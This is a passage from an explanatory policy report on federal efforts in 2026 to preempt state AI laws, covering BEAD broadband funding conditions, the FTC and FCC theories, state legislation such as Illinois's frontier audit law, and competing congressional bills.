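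States could reply that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not a decision "under" the statute, so the rule does not apply. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but McGrail notes that in *NRC v. Texas* the Supreme Court recently called this kind of review narrow and refused it where a statute offered another route to judicial review. Constitutional claims have a better chance of being heard, because courts hesitate to read a statute as blocking them. A Spending Clause claim could therefore matter more in practice than its overlap with the statutory argument suggests.

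In December 2025, states were unsure whether they would sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). They have had no final decision to challenge since then.

### The broadband guidance, from March to November

NTIA had planned to publish guidance on the leftover money in the second week of March 2026, when the AI condition was also due. Roth postponed the guidance days beforehand. She cited the response to three listening sessions, which had drawn more than 1,700 people, and said the agency needed time to review the comments.

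House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) wrote to Roth on March 10 that withholding funds over state AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful". They called it an impoundment, meaning the executive branch's refusal to spend money Congress has appropriated. They warned that it could tie up the programme in years of litigation.

Roth told a House subcommittee on June 30 that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the AI condition, as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports. She promised guidance on the leftover money "this summer". Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that her state should not have to choose between its AI laws and connecting rural communities.

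On September 3, NTIA announced that some of the money would fund another round of network construction. The round would serve places that earlier rounds had missed or that had since become eligible, for instance because a provider in another programme had defaulted. NTIA left "other uses" to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Neither that article nor StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* mentions an AI condition in the announcement.

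The new round may weaken the order's threat. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, which arguably exclude money for building networks. The Advanced Communications Law & Policy Institute at New York Law School initially estimated that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion could be available for the round, but said this could change significantly. That would leave about $12 billion to $15 billion for other purposes.

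States are still waiting for rules on the rest. The day after the announcement, NTIA said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, September 30, 2026) reported that six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had urged the Commerce Department to release the guidance.

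In early November, the department sent states lists of locations that might qualify for the new construction round. That began a roughly nine-month process (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). NTIA does not appear to have issued the AI condition or the remaining guidance since then.

Roth said the agency would also withhold BEAD money from states that enforced net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, or had affordability laws like New York's, according to Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*. A state could therefore lose broadband money, or wait longer for it, for reasons unrelated to its AI laws.

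### Other federal grants

The order also tells every agency to consider attaching AI conditions to its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who receives the money. The potential sums are much larger than BEAD's. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion in grants a year, and Bullock puts the discretionary share at more than a quarter.

He expects most of these grants to be safe, because Congress did not create them to influence AI policy. But this depends on each grant's statute, and some statutes give officials so much discretion that they might be able to refuse a state for almost any reason. A few grants may also have a real connection to technology policy. The Rhode Island ruling is a closer precedent here than for BEAD, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally applies to these programmes.

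No agency appears to have refused a state a discretionary grant because of its AI laws.

### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement that would use this ban against some state AI laws. Its two commissioners voted for the proposal, and the public had until July 31 to comment.

The FTC reasons that users reasonably expect accurate and objective answers because AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems are effective and suitable for particular tasks. A company that distorts those answers to serve an undisclosed ideological goal could be deceiving its users. If a state law requires the distortion, the company cannot obey both the state and the FTC, and the state law would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

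The commission cited Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law as an example, saying it appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier, and Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes it as already repealed. Companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with similar laws in other states also risk federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

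The theory has a gap, because a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what it has done. Suppose a state requires a developer to fix a hiring tool that marks women down for career breaks. The developer makes the change and explains it to employers. Because they know what they are buying, the developer has not misled them and has complied with both state and federal law. Bullock made this objection months before the FTC published its proposal, and he noted that Colorado's law itself required extensive disclosures. The FTC seems to concede the point by referring to "undisclosed" goals.

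It is also unclear whether such laws require false answers. Colorado's original law covered only unlawful discrimination, so Bullock reasons that it could have required an untruthful output only if some other valid law already did. In that case, the FTC's objection would be to the other law.

Even a final policy statement would only set out how the FTC reads the law and intends to enforce it. It would not bind courts and generally could not preempt state law on its own. Companies could cite it when suing a state, and the FTC could build on it in later proceedings. Bullock found no earlier instance of the FTC using its deception powers to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under Biden, the FTC had warned that selling racially biased algorithms could itself be unfair or deceptive.

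Critics also object on First Amendment grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, say that government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". xAI similarly argued that Colorado was forcing it to change Grok's answers. If those answers are protected speech, a federal agency may have no more right than a state to decide which ones are acceptable. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that made a specific false claim about its product, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

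Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the FTC has overreached before. In 1978 the commission proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress responded by curbing its powers. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version of its AI statement by early December 2026.

### The FCC's missing authority

The order asks the FCC to consider a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock thinks the likely targets include frontier transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This is the agency measure aimed most directly at those laws. The FTC's theory hardly applies to them because they do not require developers to change a model's answers.

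The FCC would need authority from Congress to override state AI laws. Its main statute, the Communications Act, covers telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Act applied to AI. Bullock reports that specialists almost universally think the Act does not.

Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, judged the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed in doing so and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, reached essentially the same conclusion. The FCC could argue that AI services reach people over communications networks, but the same is true of almost every online business.

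The courts have also become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The major questions doctrine would be another obstacle, as it is for the BEAD condition.

The Biden administration relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act, when it tried to require reporting from AI developers. A Commerce Department bureau has historically used the Act's information-gathering power, and Bullock knows of no comparable power for the FCC.

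Even without preempting state law, a federal standard could still reduce companies' paperwork if California accepted it for incident reports, as SB 53 allows. But the FCC does not appear to have opened a proceeding, and its deadline for doing so depends on a Commerce Department list that has not been published.

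## How did states, Congress, companies and campaigners respond?

Republican-led and Democratic-led states kept regulating AI in 2026, though fewer had passed AI laws by mid-year than by mid-2025. Congress did not pass the federal override Trump asked for, and by December the main bills on advanced AI would have left stronger state laws in force.

### What state officials did

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator sponsoring a frontier AI bill in Illinois, dismissed the president's threats. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The bill passed with support from both parties.

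Republicans elsewhere passed their own AI laws. Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Only California and New York had done so in 2025. Most of the new laws make operators warn users that the chatbot is not human, and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight. Iowa and Washington restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut regulated the use of AI to adjust prices based on demand or the customer.

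Many of these laws aim to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, and the Associated Press reported that the White House had said it would not target such laws. That promise goes further than the order's exemptions, which do not mention fraud or consumer protection. The Justice Department still criticised Minnesota's "nudification" ban in August.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to regulate AI development immediately. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that federal legislation must not preempt state AI rules and must let state attorneys general enforce the federal ones. Republican-governed Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame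 and colleagues, 2026).

### Did the order slow state lawmaking?

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck told the Associated Press in June. Gluck is with the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups. But Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found that only 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, down from 39 a year earlier, and that the number of laws had fallen from 121 to 109.

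Both can be true because a single legislator can introduce a bill, but passing it takes majorities and usually a governor's signature. Introductions had also been rising for years. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites estimates of 86 bills on private sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Another increase suggests that legislators were still interested, but it is weak evidence about whether the order affected what passed.

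The number of states passing laws fell by about a quarter, while the number of laws fell by about a tenth. States that did legislate passed an average of 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1.

Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1, including California, which Brennen expected to pass some AI laws. Texas, Montana and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America lists all three among the leading states for AI laws signed in 2025, and they could be three of the ten states that dropped out of the count.

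BEAD funding levels don't clearly show that the threat to broadband money deterred legislators. If it had, states with more funding should have been less likely to act. States without a new AI law did have more BEAD funding on average, at $921 million compared with $742 million for states with one, but that gap depends on California, which has a very large allocation and was counted among the states without a new law. Moving California to the other group reverses the gap, to $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for states with one. Party control also made little difference. An AI law had passed in 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control.

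Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork* concludes from Brennen's count that Trump's efforts probably changed the type of bills more than the quantity. Brennen found a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

But the move to narrower laws began before the order. States were already avoiding broad technology laws in 2025, according to CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, from a New York University research centre. Governors had also vetoed or derailed some of the broader AI bills. Brennen accepts that child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway.

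These counts can't show what legislators would have done without the order, and they leave out any bill that someone decided not to write. By December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, was describing state AI regulation as expanding, with interest from both parties, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

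### Illinois requires yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Edly-Allen's bill on July 6, making Illinois the third state with a frontier transparency law, after California and New York. The bill passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Pritzker said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

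Most of Illinois's law follows those of the other two states, including the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois added a requirement that large developers have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

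The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, called it a huge step forward but pointed out that a company could do everything it promised and still release a risky model.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that auditors may compete to be the least demanding because developers choose and pay them. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. He considers the provisions well designed but doubts that any state government has the capacity to run such a programme. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, also objected to the lack of national standards, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

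Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier laws represent about 40% of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice. Skadden lawyers instead describe the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The patchwork is fairly uniform for frontier developers because the three laws impose similar core duties, and the audit is the main extra burden. The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged the Illinois law.

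### What companies wanted

Companies that favour a single national standard say differing state rules are hard to follow. Project DISCO (2026), a policy blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, notes that legislators borrow and adapt ideas from other states. A company operating nationally may therefore have to track many changing versions of the same rule.

The Consumer Federation of America, which opposes the order, disputes how large the problem is. It counts 219 AI bills signed in 2025, far more than some other tallies, but says most are not substantive or apply only to specific sectors. States that Trump won in 2024 produced 62% of the 219.

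OpenAI and Anthropic preferred a federal framework but also supported the Illinois bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told state senators in April that the federal government had the resources and expertise to lead on frontier safety. She added that Illinois, California and New York could help set "a de facto national direction" if their laws were aligned.

xAI took the opposite course and sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. It complies with California's SB 53, but Bullock describes its published safety framework as "barebones" and says the state has no realistic way to demand more.

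The leading developers' public positions shifted further in the autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI made the same pledge as Anthropic and put the training of its most capable models on hold. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier in September, signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with leading AI executives on September 29. These commitments made it harder to present the industry as united behind minimal regulation, though they did not settle whether federal rules should replace state ones.

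### The White House framework and the House draft

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, urging Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new federal agency to write rules. The framework would also shield developers from lawsuits, not require licences for training data, and ban government intervention in AI content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The administration also asked for laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

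Technology companies praised the framework, but it lacked enough support in Congress to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Republicans have. Writing for the pro-market think tank TechFreedom, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had long favoured more oversight of AI, and she wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to back the bill.

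The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits every six months. Federally licensed auditors would assess whether the safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

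This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The draft exempted general laws and laws on how people use or sell AI. But many state laws do not separate development from use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out. A law that makes a company tell users they are talking to a chatbot would probably survive. If a state required the company to train the chatbot differently to protect children, a judge might decide that the state was regulating development.

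Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also said the bill would preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of the state's law on watermarking AI content. Neither is a frontier safety law, so by its sponsor's account the bill would have displaced more than the state frontier laws it most closely copied.

### Who would accept preemption?

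Some campaigners opposed the trade itself. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would replace a floor on state legislation with a federal ceiling, so states could not respond to new harms while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

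Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, also opposed the draft, but on narrower grounds. He praised its attention to catastrophic risk and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that standard, a bill with stronger protections could justify some preemption.

Bullock supports what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on frontier audits, transparency and incident reporting with robust federal versions. Federal officials could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, and require safety frameworks to meet a minimum quality. He also wants the government to start building expertise now, because it may need to regulate much more powerful systems within a few years.

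Even so, he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent on its scope, and he doubted they would confine it to frontier safety laws. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if the sponsors clearly limited it to those laws.

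Carson's objection is harder to resolve by redrafting. Even if federal protections fully matched the state ones they replaced, states could not add protections that Congress had not thought of, such as the audits Illinois had just invented. The draft's three-year limit reduces this problem, though three years is a long time in AI. Bullock replies that states cannot regulate the most dangerous systems well, so a capable federal regulator would justify losing some state experimentation.

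Civil liberties and consumer groups had worried from the start that banning state regulation would be a gift to AI companies. In June, the White House was reported to be negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass federal age verification and two bills. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms protect minors from certain harms, and the NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, was leading work on the text, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026).

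The package might have won over Republicans whose main concern was children, but it drew new opposition from free speech groups. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* noted that the parties were already divided over whether the Kids Online Safety Act should itself override state laws. Congress had not passed the package by early December.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

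On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier oversight section of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its stated aim was still to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems, welcomed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

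House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Later bills were stricter on companies and left states more room to regulate. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could add stronger protections. Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

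Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, this time without Obernolte as a formal partner. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, Targeted News Service reported.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

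None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's change is the clearest example, since she had accepted a three-year override in June. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.
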